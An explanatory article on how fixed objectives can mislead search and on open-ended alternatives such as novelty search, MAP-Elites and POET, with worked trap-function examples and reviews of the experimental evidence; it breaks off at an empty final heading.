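# Fixed objectives and open-ended search in scientific discovery

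## What an objective is, and how it can mislead a search

Most scientific research works towards stated goals, and funders ask how much progress each project has made. Some computer scientists argue that this habit fails for the most ambitious goals. They say the discoveries that lead to a distant goal rarely look like progress towards it, so anyone who keeps only the results that look like progress will discard the ones that matter. They recommend open-ended search, which has no final goal and is run in the hope that it will keep producing new and worthwhile results. The argument comes from evolutionary computation, a field in which programs solve problems by varying a population of candidate solutions and selecting among them. Its advocates extend it to mathematics, art and technology.

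### Research as a search

Treating research as a search means picturing a very large set of candidates, such as molecules, designs, programs or proofs. The searcher starts somewhere, makes small changes, scores the results and decides which to keep. An objective is a stated goal together with a measure of how close a candidate comes to it. "Cure this cancer" is only a goal because it doesn't include a measure, whereas "shrink this tumour in mice as far as possible" is an objective. This objective is also a proxy, because tumour size in mice stands in for what people want, which is for patients to live longer.

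Some objectives are checkable targets, meaning that a program or fixed procedure can confirm success. The clearest example is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It settles whether a proof is complete but does not measure how close a failed attempt came, so it can check a proof without guiding the search for one. The program or procedure that scores or accepts candidates is called the evaluator, and in evolutionary computation the score is called the fitness function.

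Researchers often picture scores as heights in a landscape where similar candidates lie side by side. A search that only moves uphill will stop at the first summit it reaches. That summit is a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, although better ones may exist elsewhere. A stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not it scores well. An uphill-only search rejects stepping stones that score lower than its current candidate, so it can miss the results they lead to.

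The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley give an everyday example of this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011): a woven finger trap, which tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers straight out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in, but a score based on how far apart the fingers are would count that move as a loss. Their robotics example is a two-legged walker rewarded for distance travelled. Early in training, it can travel farthest by falling over at full length, and getting better at falling does not lead to walking.

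Their claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, in the same paper, is that direct pursuit may never reach some objectives in a reasonable time. The strong form is the hypothesis of a companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They add that the more ambitious the objective, the less reliably a rising score indicates that the search is getting nearer to it. One worked example can establish the weak form but not the strong one, which is a claim about how common such objectives are.

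### A trap in four bits

In a problem small enough to check by hand, candidates are strings of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus the number of ones in it. The searcher uses steepest ascent, which tries every one-bit change, keeps the one that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it.

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Score | Changes needed to reach 1111 | Where steepest ascent ends |
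|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1111 |

From 1100, removing a one raises the score to 2 and adding a one lowers it to 0, so the climber removes both ones in turn and ends at 0000, where every change lowers the score by a point. Only 5 of the 16 possible starts lead to the best string: 1111 and its four neighbours. Those neighbours are the only stepping stones to the goal, and they have the lowest score. A climber that instead accepts the first improvement it happens to try does worse. From 1110 all four possible changes are improvements, but three of them lead away from 1111, so its chance of reaching 1111 from a random start is 2 in 16.

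Researchers call this a trap function, and they usually join several traps end to end and add up the scores. With ten traps, the climber has to start on the right side in every one, and the chance of that is (5/16)^10, or about 9 in a million.

The score is still useful despite that figure. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion strings, and blind guessing would need about that many tries on average. A climb takes roughly 540 evaluations, and about 113,000 restarts would be enough on average, for a total of some 60 million evaluations. So although the deceptive score misdirects almost every climb, climbing still beats guessing by a factor of about 18,000. Someone who knew where each block began and ended would need only 160 evaluations, by trying all 16 settings of the first block, keeping the best, and moving on to the next. The score is the same in all three cases, but the searcher uses it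 differently, which matters when deciding what to blame for a failed search.

### Measuring how well a score guides

One way to measure how well a score guides a search is to check whether better-scoring candidates are nearer the goal. In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, Jones and Forrest proposed using the correlation between score and distance, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Distance is the number of bits in which a candidate differs from the best string. A score with a correlation of −1 would be a perfect guide, rising linearly as the distance falls.

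For the four-bit trap, the mean score is 1.3125 and the mean distance is 2. The covariance is 0.375 and the standard deviations are about 1.10 and 1, which gives a correlation of about +0.34. Higher-scoring strings therefore tend to be further from the goal. According to *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997), Jones classed a problem as misleading if the correlation was above +0.15 and straightforward if it was below −0.15. Values in between require a look at the plot of scores against distances. The trap is well inside the misleading range.

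The correlation is a crude measure of how likely a climber is to succeed. Ten blocks give the same +0.34 as one block, because the covariance and variances all grow tenfold, but the climber's chance of success drops from 31 per cent to 9 in a million. Raising the score for 1111 from 4 to 10 in a single block changes the correlation to −0.16, which counts as straightforward, yet steepest ascent still succeeds from the same 5 starts and fails from the same 11.

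Altenberg also challenged the measure, using a function whose score falls as the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string rises. He adjusted it so that score and distance show no visible relation and their correlation is practically zero. A genetic algorithm, which makes new strings by cutting two existing ones at the same point and swapping their tails, nevertheless solved the 24-bit version in all of 200 runs. On 50 bits it succeeded in 41 per cent of runs after sampling about a billionth of the possible strings. A single swap can change many bits at once, and when Altenberg counted distance in swaps instead of single bits, the correlation correctly predicted success. Whether a score helps or misleads a search therefore depends on the moves available to the searcher.

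Computing Jones and Forrest's measure also requires knowing the problem's best answer, which researchers have for test functions but not for open research questions. They therefore can't use the measure to show in advance that an ambitious scientific objective is deceptive.

### Two meanings of "deceptive"

The engineer David Goldberg introduced deception as a technical term in 1987, in work on genetic algorithms. His definition relies on schemas, which are templates that fix some bits and leave the others open. The schema 1\*\*0 covers every four-bit string that begins with 1 and ends with 0. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains the building blocks hypothesis, according to which a genetic algorithm first detects which short schemas have high average scores and then combines them into longer ones. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense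 when the short schemas with the highest average scores do not combine into the best string.

Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993) give a precise test for deception in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*. The test compares the average scores of schemas that fix the same positions. If the schema containing the false summit scores at least as well as each of the others, that set of positions is deceptive. If this holds for every set short of the whole string, the function is fully deceptive. The four-bit trap meets this condition. Strings beginning with 0 average 1.5, and strings beginning with 1 average 1.125. With two bits fixed, 00\*\* averages 2 against 1.25 for 11\*\*, and with three, 000\* averages 2.5 against 2 for 111\*. These averages weight all strings equally, whereas a running algorithm evaluates only its current population, so the test describes the problem better than it describes any particular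 run. The score of the best string matters here too. If 1111 scored 10, the schema 111\* would average 5 and the function would no longer be fully deceptive.

Deception also depends on how candidates are encoded. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, give a family of fully deceptive functions shaped much like the trap, and a recoding that makes each of them fully easy, so that all the schemas favour the right answer. The recoding keeps the candidates and their scores but changes the string that represents each candidate, and therefore which candidates are neighbours. Applied to the four-bit trap, it puts the best candidate one bit away from the false summit. Steepest ascent then succeeds from 11 of the 16 starts instead of 5, and its chance of success on ten blocks rises from 9 in a million to about 2.4 per cent.

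Lehman and Stanley knowingly use the word more loosely. For them a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, with a reasonable representation and reasonable settings, will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. They chose this definition to place the fault in the objective rather than in the algorithm. The recoding result complicates that choice, because an objective that misleads under one representation and guides under another is at fault only relative to how the candidates are described. Lehman and Stanley can reply that "reasonable" already covers this, but for an unsolved problem nobody knows which representation will turn out to be reasonable, and finding it may take most of the effort.

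### Whether the strong claim is true by definition

The looser definition also risks making the claim "ambitious objectives are deceptive" true by definition. Lehman and Stanley use "ambitious" informally. If it describes an objective that available methods cannot reach soon, then it means much the same as "deceptive", which describes an objective that reasonable methods cannot reach soon.

Under the technical definition of deception, a hard problem is not necessarily a deceptive one. Jones and Forrest report deceptive problems that are easy and difficult problems that are not deceptive. Das and Whitley (1991) had earlier equated difficulty with deception in the title of their paper, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Forrest and Mitchell studied a set of functions on which a genetic algorithm did strikingly badly, worse than simple hill climbing, although researchers had expected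 some of them to be easy. They concluded that several independent factors make a search hard, and they warned against focusing on deception alone.

A combination lock with 40 switches, whose evaluator returns 1 for the right setting and 0 for every other, is deceptive in the loose sense that no reasonable algorithm will open it quickly. The score offers no guidance, but it doesn't lead a search away from the answer either. A search can also fail because each evaluation takes a month, or because the space is too large for the time allowed. Lehman and Stanley explain their definition by saying that the gradient in a deceptive problem leads to local optima. That condition is narrower than failure in reasonable time, and the strong claim requires it.

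The claim is empirical only if ambition is measured by something other than failure. Lehman and Stanley used the length of the shortest route to the goal as a measure of difficulty in 360 randomly generated mazes. They evolved programs to steer a simulated robot and rewarded them for ending close to the goal. Success fell as the routes grew longer, but it also fell for programs selected at random and for programs rewarded only for doing something new, a method called novelty search that did better overall. Few mazes with routes longer than 80 steps were reliably solved by any method. Since the decline also appears where no objective was in use, it can't count against objectives. Only the gap between the methods bears on the strong claim.

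The claim also needs evidence about the path. In the trap, anyone can list the strings between 0000 and 1111 and see that they score 2, 1 and 0 before the jump to 4. A similar test for science would take a goal that people eventually reached, list the intermediate results it depended on, and check whether those results looked worse than their rivals by the measures people used at the time. The strong form of the claim is that for most distant goals, the necessary steps would have scored worse than other candidates on any sensible measure of closeness. That might be true or false, but the trap function is not evidence for it, because somebody designed the trap to behave that way.

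### Remedies that keep the objective

Specialists have known about local optima for decades and have developed remedies. Most of these keep the same score but change how the search responds to it.

Diversity maintenance keeps a population from converging on one peak. In fitness sharing, similar candidates compete mainly with one another, which leaves room for others in distant parts of the search space. Crowding, a related method, makes each new candidate compete with the parent it most resembles. Qiao (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, tested crowding on six four-bit traps over 1,000 runs. Even when the starting population contained a solved copy of every block, ordinary recombination kept breaking the blocks up, and crowding found the best string only about half the time.

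Simulated annealing works on a single candidate and sometimes accepts a change for the worse. In the usual version, the chance of accepting a loss of size Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers during the search. To get from 0000 to 1111, the search has to accept three losses of one point each, which has probability e^(−3/T), and it must also pick the right bits by chance. For a block of k bits, the probability of accepting all the losses is e^(−(k − 1)/T). Annealing therefore copes well with narrow valleys, but the time it needs grows exponentially with their width.

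Graded tasks replace the one distant objective with a sequence of nearer ones. A trainer might reward the two-legged robot first for standing, then for shifting its weight, and only later for distance. Lehman and Stanley object that whoever designs the sequence must already know the stepping stones, which are unknown for an ambitious goal. They object that the other remedies all still take their direction from the same score, which leaves the "underlying pathology" untreated. If false summits are everywhere, a diverse population will occupy many of them, and annealing will wander from one to the next.

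Qiao's proofs partly show how much a misleading score hinders a search. They compare two methods that use the same score on m traps of k bits each, and show that a search can still succeed if it moves the right groups of bits together. One method flips bits at random and keeps the result if it is no worse. To rescue a block that has settled on zeros, it must flip all k bits at once, and the upper bound on its expected number of evaluations grows as ln(m)·(mk)^k. The other method, GOMEA, swaps whole groups of bits between members of a population. Given the correct grouping of bits, it has an upper bound that grows as m³·2^k and holds with high probability. For ten blocks of eight bits, ignoring the constant factors that these bounds omit, the first expression is about 4 × 10^15 and the second is 256,000.

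The method escapes the trap only if somebody tells it what the units are. In one of Qiao's illustrations with three-bit blocks, a wrong grouping makes the method treat two blocks as one unit. It then trades 111 011 for 000 000 because the total score goes up, and so discards a block it had already solved. Programs can try to learn the grouping from the population, but Qiao's analysis assumes a correct one and leaves the learning to future work. Lehman and Stanley's objection therefore holds in part, since a sufficiently uninformative score will not supply the extra direction the search needs. They call it an open question whether any method that relies on such a score alone can work. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, under which no search method does best across all possible problems. Those theorems apply equally to searches that ignore the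 objective, and Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search is no panacea.

### Scores and research agents

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises them with little human direction. If its operators give it a test score to raise and it keeps whatever raises the score, it is climbing in this section's sense, and the same arithmetic applies. Speed helps only when each evaluation is quick. At a thousandth of a second each, the 60 million evaluations needed to solve ten traps by repeated restarts take about 17 hours, so nobody would notice that the objective was deceptive. At an hour each, a plausible time for training a small model or running a laboratory assay, they take almost 7,000 years.

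Agents also make larger moves than single bit flips. A system that rewrites a whole procedure can cross a valley that would stop a one-bit climber, provided it knows enough about the problem to change the right parts together. Knowing the blocks gives the same advantage in the trap. A person working towards the same score can also keep a low-scoring result because it seems odd or promising. An agent that deletes every candidate scoring below its current best would lose such results. Starting from 0000, it would delete 1110, which has the lowest possible score but is one bit flip away from the answer.

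## Novelty search: rewarding what is new instead of what is close

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that rewards behaviour unlike anything found before and ignores the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* to get around misleading scores, and they tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives*. Their two-legged robot earns credit for each way of falling only once. After the search has found the easy ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

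### The algorithm

Turning an ordinary evolutionary algorithm into a novelty search takes one change, which is to replace the fitness function with a novelty score. The program runs each candidate and records a description of what it did. For a robot in a maze, this might be the two coordinates of the spot where it stopped. The set of all possible descriptions is the behaviour space. The program then compares each description with those of the other current candidates and with an archive, a stored collection of past candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. It finds the k closest descriptions and averages their distances from the candidate. Lehman and Stanley call this average the sparseness:

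ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour in behaviour space, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The designer chooses k, which was 15 in the 2011 experiments, and decides how to measure distance. Candidates with the highest sparseness become parents of the next generation. Any candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold also enters the archive. Programs usually raise this threshold when too many candidates enter and lower it when none do.

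Suppose four robots stop 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres along a hall. The goal is at 4 metres, behind a barrier at 3 metres that only the last robot got round. With k = 2, the robot at 0 has a sparseness of 1.5, because its two nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 metres away. The robot at 1 scores 1, the robot at 2 scores 1.5, and the robot at 10 scores (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. Novelty search therefore breeds mainly from the robot that got round the barrier. A score for closeness to the goal would rank that robot last, because it stopped 6 metres from the goal and the others stopped 4, 3 and 2 metres from it.

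The scores change as the search goes on. If two offspring of the far robot stop at 9 and 11 metres, the nearest neighbours of the robot at 10 are now 1 metre away, and its sparseness drops from 8.5 to 1 although its behaviour is the same. The archive stops the search from cycling through the same behaviours, because a later robot that stops at 10 metres will score low even if the current population has moved elsewhere.

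Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been and favours no particular region. Novelty search does use a score to decide which candidates reproduce, but that score doesn't measure closeness to a goal. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, though novelty can increase without producing more of them.

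### Two mazes and a walking robot

The main experiment used a simulated robot with six sensors for nearby walls and four that gave the direction of the goal. A small neural network steered the robot. An established algorithm called NEAT evolved these networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings and changed only the reward. One version rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, measured in a straight line, another rewarded them for stopping far from where other robots had stopped, and a third assigned scores at random. Each version had 40 runs on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

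In the medium maze, objective-based search and novelty search both succeeded in every run. Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-based search needed 56,334, although individual runs varied widely. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the route to the goal first led robots far away from it. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in 3 and random selection in 4.

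The same NEAT program nearly always solved the maze under a different reward, so NEAT can't explain those 37 failures. Nor can a lack of diversity maintenance, because NEAT already includes fitness sharing. Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing the objective caused the failures. It is safer to conclude only that this particular objective caused them, because it measured distance straight through the walls. Distance measured along the corridors would not have drawn robots into the dead ends, though calculating it requires a map. Lehman and Stanley could answer that nobody has a map for an ambitious goal, which is a fair point, but a maze experiment can't establish it.

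The second task was to make a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search described each robot by the position of its centre of mass at every second. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 metres for evolution that rewarded distance. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from rewarding distance covered 6.8. The robot learned a repeating stride in 80 per cent of novelty runs, while more than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

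Two features of the experiment limit what this comparison shows. Researchers who evolve walking robots usually help the search, for example by making the legs move symmetrically or by starting with an easier task. Lehman and Stanley left out all such help to keep the problem hard, so they showed only that novelty search beat an objective without it. The two methods also had slightly different information, because novelty search's description of behaviour recorded the timing of the robot's movements and the distance score did not. Lehman and Stanley argue, perhaps rightly, that adding timing to the score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

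Novelty search doesn't use the goal to choose parents, but the program still has to check every candidate against the goal to know when to stop. In the maze experiment, it stopped when a robot came within five units of the target. In the walking experiment, the researchers used distance to pick out the best robot from each run. Someone who ignores an objective while searching therefore still needs a way to recognise success.

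### When the description of behaviour fails

Lehman and Stanley also looked for conditions that would make their method fail. They varied what the program recorded about each robot in the hard maze, and in one test they changed the maze itself.

| What the program recorded | Maze | Result for novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | Hard | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| 200 positions along the route | Hard | No significant loss of performance |
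| Final square on a 4 × 4 grid | Hard | About three times as many evaluations |
| Fitness, meaning closeness to the goal | Hard | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |
| Final position | Hard, with two outer walls removed | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |

Removing two outer walls let robots wander off into empty space. A robot there could stop somewhere new by turning slightly as it left, without learning anything about corridors, so the novelty score kept rising while the search hardly advanced. Objective-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, which was not significantly worse than novelty search. In the enclosed maze, the outer walls had helped novelty search because robots ran out of easy new places to stop and could raise their scores only by learning to get past obstacles.

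Using fitness as the description made all positions at the same distance from the goal count as the same behaviour. A robot on the right route could therefore look familiar because another robot, equally far from the goal, had got stuck in a dead end. The coarse grid also discarded information, but it merged only neighbouring positions, and novelty search still worked. How a description grouped the candidates mattered more here than how much detail it kept.

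Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, turn this observation into a testable rule. A candidate's prospects are how likely its descendants are to reach each level of fitness after a given number of mutations. If two candidates have the same prospects, the description should treat them as the same, because exploring both is a waste. In one of their examples, candidates occupy a 4 × 4 grid with the best one in the top right corner, and each mutation moves to an adjacent square or stays put. The top left and bottom right corners have the same prospects by symmetry, so a good description merges them. Merging candidates with different prospects makes the space smaller but can hide the useful one. Their experiments on an artificial task and several mazes largely supported the rule. A designer can't apply it directly, though, because calculating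 the prospects requires knowing the fitness of every candidate, which would already identify the best one.

The designer therefore has to guess, and a good guess contains knowledge of the task. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, the designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how they affect it. That is less than a trainer needs to know to design a sequence of graded tasks, but it can still determine whether the search succeeds. In the 40-bit trap, for example, the best string is all ones. If the program describes each string by its number of ones, there are only 41 possible descriptions and the best string is at one end of the range, so a search for unseen counts will soon reach it. If the best string were an unknown mixture of 20 ones and 20 zeros, about 138 billion strings would share its count. Once the search had found one of them, it would give no reward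 for finding the others.

Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, found that simple summaries of a whole simulation were enough for a group of robots that had to share a resource. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) proposes a program that learns the behaviour space instead of using a hand-made one. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that without a general notion of behaviour, researchers have few ways to compare descriptions. This makes it hard to tell how much of a success is due to novelty search and how much to the person who chose the description.

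### Large spaces and mixed rewards

The open maze was an early sign of a wider problem. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) review earlier experiments in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* and conclude that novelty search can struggle in vast behaviour spaces, because much of its effort goes to regions that have nothing to do with the task. The usual remedy is to reward both novelty and closeness to the goal.

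Gomes and colleagues compared several ways of combining novelty with closeness to the goal on six mazes, with 30 runs of each version per maze. The mazes differed in how deceptive they were and in how much of the space a robot could ignore on its way to the goal, which was about 30 per cent in their version of the hard maze and 99.5 per cent in an open one. Two mixtures did best overall. One added novelty and closeness with equal weights, and the other treated them as separate aims and favoured candidates that no rival beat on both. Each solved the maze in significantly more runs than novelty alone or the objective alone, and the two did not differ significantly. A mixture that gave novelty three quarters of the weight was little better than pure novelty search.

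So even in these mazes, the distance to the goal was useful information. But a version that gave no credit to candidates below the median for closeness did worse on the most deceptive mazes than a search that ignored closeness. Lehman and Stanley's argument predicts this result, since the rule throws out low-scoring stepping stones. Mixed rewards are still used. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), for example, adds novelty to the objective value in a method that works on several tasks at once.

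The rule that only the most novel candidates enter the archive does not seem essential to the method's success. In the same comparison, Gomes and colleagues found that storing randomly chosen candidates worked better than storing the most novel ones, and that having no archive at all could work almost as well if k was small. Salehi and colleagues (2021), however, read earlier experiments as showing that an archive makes novelty estimates more reliable and exploration more even.

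### Novelty search as even sampling

Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like a uniform random search of the behaviour space. A program can't sample that space directly. It can change the connections in a robot's neural network, but it can't choose a spot and produce a network that makes the robot stop there. Novelty search gets round this by repeatedly favouring whatever lands in thinly covered areas. Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, reaches a compatible result for simplified versions of the method, which settle into an evenly spaced covering of the space. *Abandoning Objectives* had distinguished novelty search from random search by showing that it beat random selection of parents. That is consistent with Doncieux and colleagues' account, because picking parents at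 random does not spread behaviour evenly.

On this account, the number of trials a search needs depends on how much of the reachable space counts as success. If the goal takes up a thousandth of the space, about a thousand evenly spread trials should be enough on average. If a description has ten independent coordinates and success requires each to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one trial in 10 billion will succeed. The open maze fits this pattern. In the version Gomes and colleagues used, only one in 200 evenly spread trials would land in the part of the space that matters, compared with seven in ten in their hard maze.

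Novelty search did well even with Lehman and Stanley's 400-number description, but any route that ended at the goal counted as a solution, so only the last of the robot's 200 recorded positions had to be right. The extra numbers made the space larger without making success much rarer. Tasks that require many independent things to be right at once would be a much harder test.

Novelty search may do more than sample the behaviour space evenly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that the method also favours candidates for which small changes produce very different behaviour. Selecting these candidates as parents makes later exploration easier, which drawing points at random would not do.

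### Splitting the objective

Another challenge comes from a method that keeps the objective and does not measure novelty. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) divide one score into many and choose parents by lexicase selection. Each time it chooses a parent, the program puts the partial scores in a new random order. It keeps the candidates that do best on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the scores run out.

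In their deceptive maze, a robot earns reward at each step for moving closer to the goal. The researchers divided the maze into squares and added up the reward separately for each. Suppose one robot gains 6 points in the western half by heading into a dead end and never reaches the east. Another loses 3 points in the west while going round a wall, then gains 5 in the east. Their totals are 6 and 2, so a search that uses only the total always prefers the first robot. Lexicase selection chooses the second whenever it considers the eastern score first, which is half the time. Both methods use the same rewards, but the second robot's progress in the east can't be seen from its total.

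Lexicase selection failed to solve the deceptive maze with a single total score but succeeded with 4, 16 or 64 partial scores. It also found solutions faster than MAP-Elites, which stores the best candidate of each different kind. The second task was a knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit every square exactly once. Lexicase selection produced longer tours than MAP-Elites when it had 16 or 64 partial scores. Splitting the maze reward by time instead of place worked about as well, so the researchers did not need to choose the regions carefully.

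The evidence is limited to ten runs per method, and the researchers did not compare lexicase selection with novelty search. The results still count against the claim that only abandoning the objective can overcome deception. Lexicase selection derives its finer rewards from the same goal, and it kept useful detours without anyone defining what makes a behaviour new. However, it needs a score that can be split into parts, which a proof checker that returns only "valid" or "invalid" does not provide.

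### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. The theorem applies to finite sets of candidates and possible scores. It measures performance by the scores obtained after a given number of evaluations, not counting repeat evaluations of the same candidate.

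The four-bit strings show why. There are 16 strings, and if each can score 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, there are 5^16, or about 153 billion, possible score functions, including the trap. Suppose a searcher has seen the scores of six strings. Among all the functions that agree with those six scores, any unseen string has each of the five possible scores in exactly a fifth of cases. The searcher therefore has no basis for preferring one unseen string to another, and every rule for choosing the next one does equally well on average across these functions.

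No search method, including novelty search, can therefore overcome deception in every problem. But the theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good at the problems people actually face. In most of those 153 billion functions, similar strings have unrelated scores. In a maze, by contrast, robots that stop near each other are about equally far from the goal, and the walls limit where they can go. Methods that exploit such regularities can do better than others across a class of problems, and only experiments or a proof about that class can show which ones do.

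### How far "often outperforms" holds

Lehman and Stanley write that searching without regard to the objective "can often outperform searching explicitly for the objective". The theorem rules out an advantage across all possible problems, so "often" must refer to a narrower set. The evidence is good for enclosed mazes. Novelty search did better over 360 mazes that they generated randomly rather than choosing by hand, and they report that the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the original maze result with a different evolutionary algorithm. They can also point to successes with the walking robot, a standard test in which a simulated ant follows a trail, and a search for hidden bugs in software models. But researchers mostly chose such tasks because objectives were known to have trouble with them, so these successes can't show how common such tasks are.

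The claim also depends on what novelty search is compared with. It holds best when the alternative is to maximize a single score. Mixed rewards beat novelty search in Gomes and colleagues' mazes, and lexicase selection solved a deceptive maze without it. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is "better". They suggest using it to find approximate solutions and then using an objective to refine them, because novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution it has already found.

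The open maze may be the more relevant test for scientific research, because the set of possible experiments has no boundary. A chemist could make new molecules indefinitely by adding one carbon atom at a time, and learn little from most of them. Lehman and Stanley suggest setting a minimum standard that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. In nature that standard is surviving long enough to reproduce, but in research someone has to choose it. If it required visible progress towards the goal, it would bring back the problem that novelty search was meant to avoid.

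## Keeping many kinds of solution: archives and quality diversity

Quality diversity is a compromise between pursuing a goal and pursuing novelty. It still scores candidates against the goal, but compares scores only among candidates of the same kind. If the score is speed, for example, a bacterium competes with other bacteria and not with bears. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines the task as finding the best candidate in every niche, even where the best is poor. A designer chooses the niches, which together cover the behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley built the first such method in 2011. It rewarded candidates for being novel and for outscoring their 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour space.

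### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simpler method called MAP-Elites, which later AI systems borrowed. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, and each cell can hold one candidate. The program places some random candidates in their cells, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of its candidate, and measures the copy's score and features. It puts the copy in the cell that matches those features if the cell is empty or the copy outscores the occupant, and otherwise discards it. At the end, the grid holds the fastest robot found for each combination of height range and weight range.

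MAP-Elites can overcome a misleading score, such as the one in the four-bit trap that leads most climbs away from 1111. Suppose the search starts from 0000 and the only feature is the number of ones, which gives a row of five cells.

| Cell (number of ones) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string the cell might hold | 0000 | 1000 | 1100 | 1110 | 1111 |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

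Changing one bit of 0000 gives a string such as 1000. It scores only 2, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. Changing another bit can then fill the cell for two ones, and a third change can fill the cell for three. The string in that cell has the lowest score in the grid, but one more change turns it into the best string. A climber starting from 0000 would have rejected the change to 1000.

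When the cells up to j ones are full, the program picks the last of them with probability 1/(j + 1) and then turns a zero into a one with probability (4 − j)/4. The average wait for the next cell is 4(j + 1)/(4 − j) evaluations, and the four waits add up to about 26 evaluations. Trying all 16 strings would be faster, but for a single trap of 20 bits, the same calculation gives about 1,100 evaluations, compared with more than a million to try every string.

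Like novelty search, the method depends on a well-chosen description. If the feature were the first bit, the grid would have two cells, one holding 0000 and the other 1000. The program would discard 1100 because it scores less than 1000, and the search would be stuck. Adding features can prevent this, but the grid grows quickly. Recording the number of ones separately in each of ten joined traps would take 5^10 cells, or nearly 10 million.

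Mouret and Clune tried the method on neural networks that had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. Their grid sorted networks by the length of their connections and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, the best network from MAP-Elites was significantly better than the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers, though they called these data preliminary. They also traced the ancestry of four networks, which often ran through distant parts of the grid, although most networks had a parent nearby. They cite a separate experiment in which searching for all the cells at once produced better candidates in each cell than searching for each cell separately. That is more direct evidence for stepping stones, because the candidates for other cells were the only extra help.

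### Minimal criteria and POET

Minimal-criterion selection drops the ranking that MAP-Elites still does within each cell. Any candidate that meets a set standard may reproduce, and exceeding the standard gives no further advantage. Lehman and Stanley suggested a minimum standard of this kind for novelty search.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applies a minimal criterion to tasks. Its program invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. Each course has its own walker. From time to time the program alters a course to make a new one, which it keeps only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. This way, nobody has to foresee that a walker trained to step over stumps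 might be the best starting point for a course with gaps.

Wang and colleagues then compared POET with training directly on the hard courses it had produced. Direct training failed on many of them, and so did training on a series of courses that led straight from an easy one to the target. The route clearly mattered for those courses. But POET had invented and solved them itself, so the comparison can't show that it would reach a course someone else chose. *Enhanced POET* (2020) also acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

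### Archives of programs

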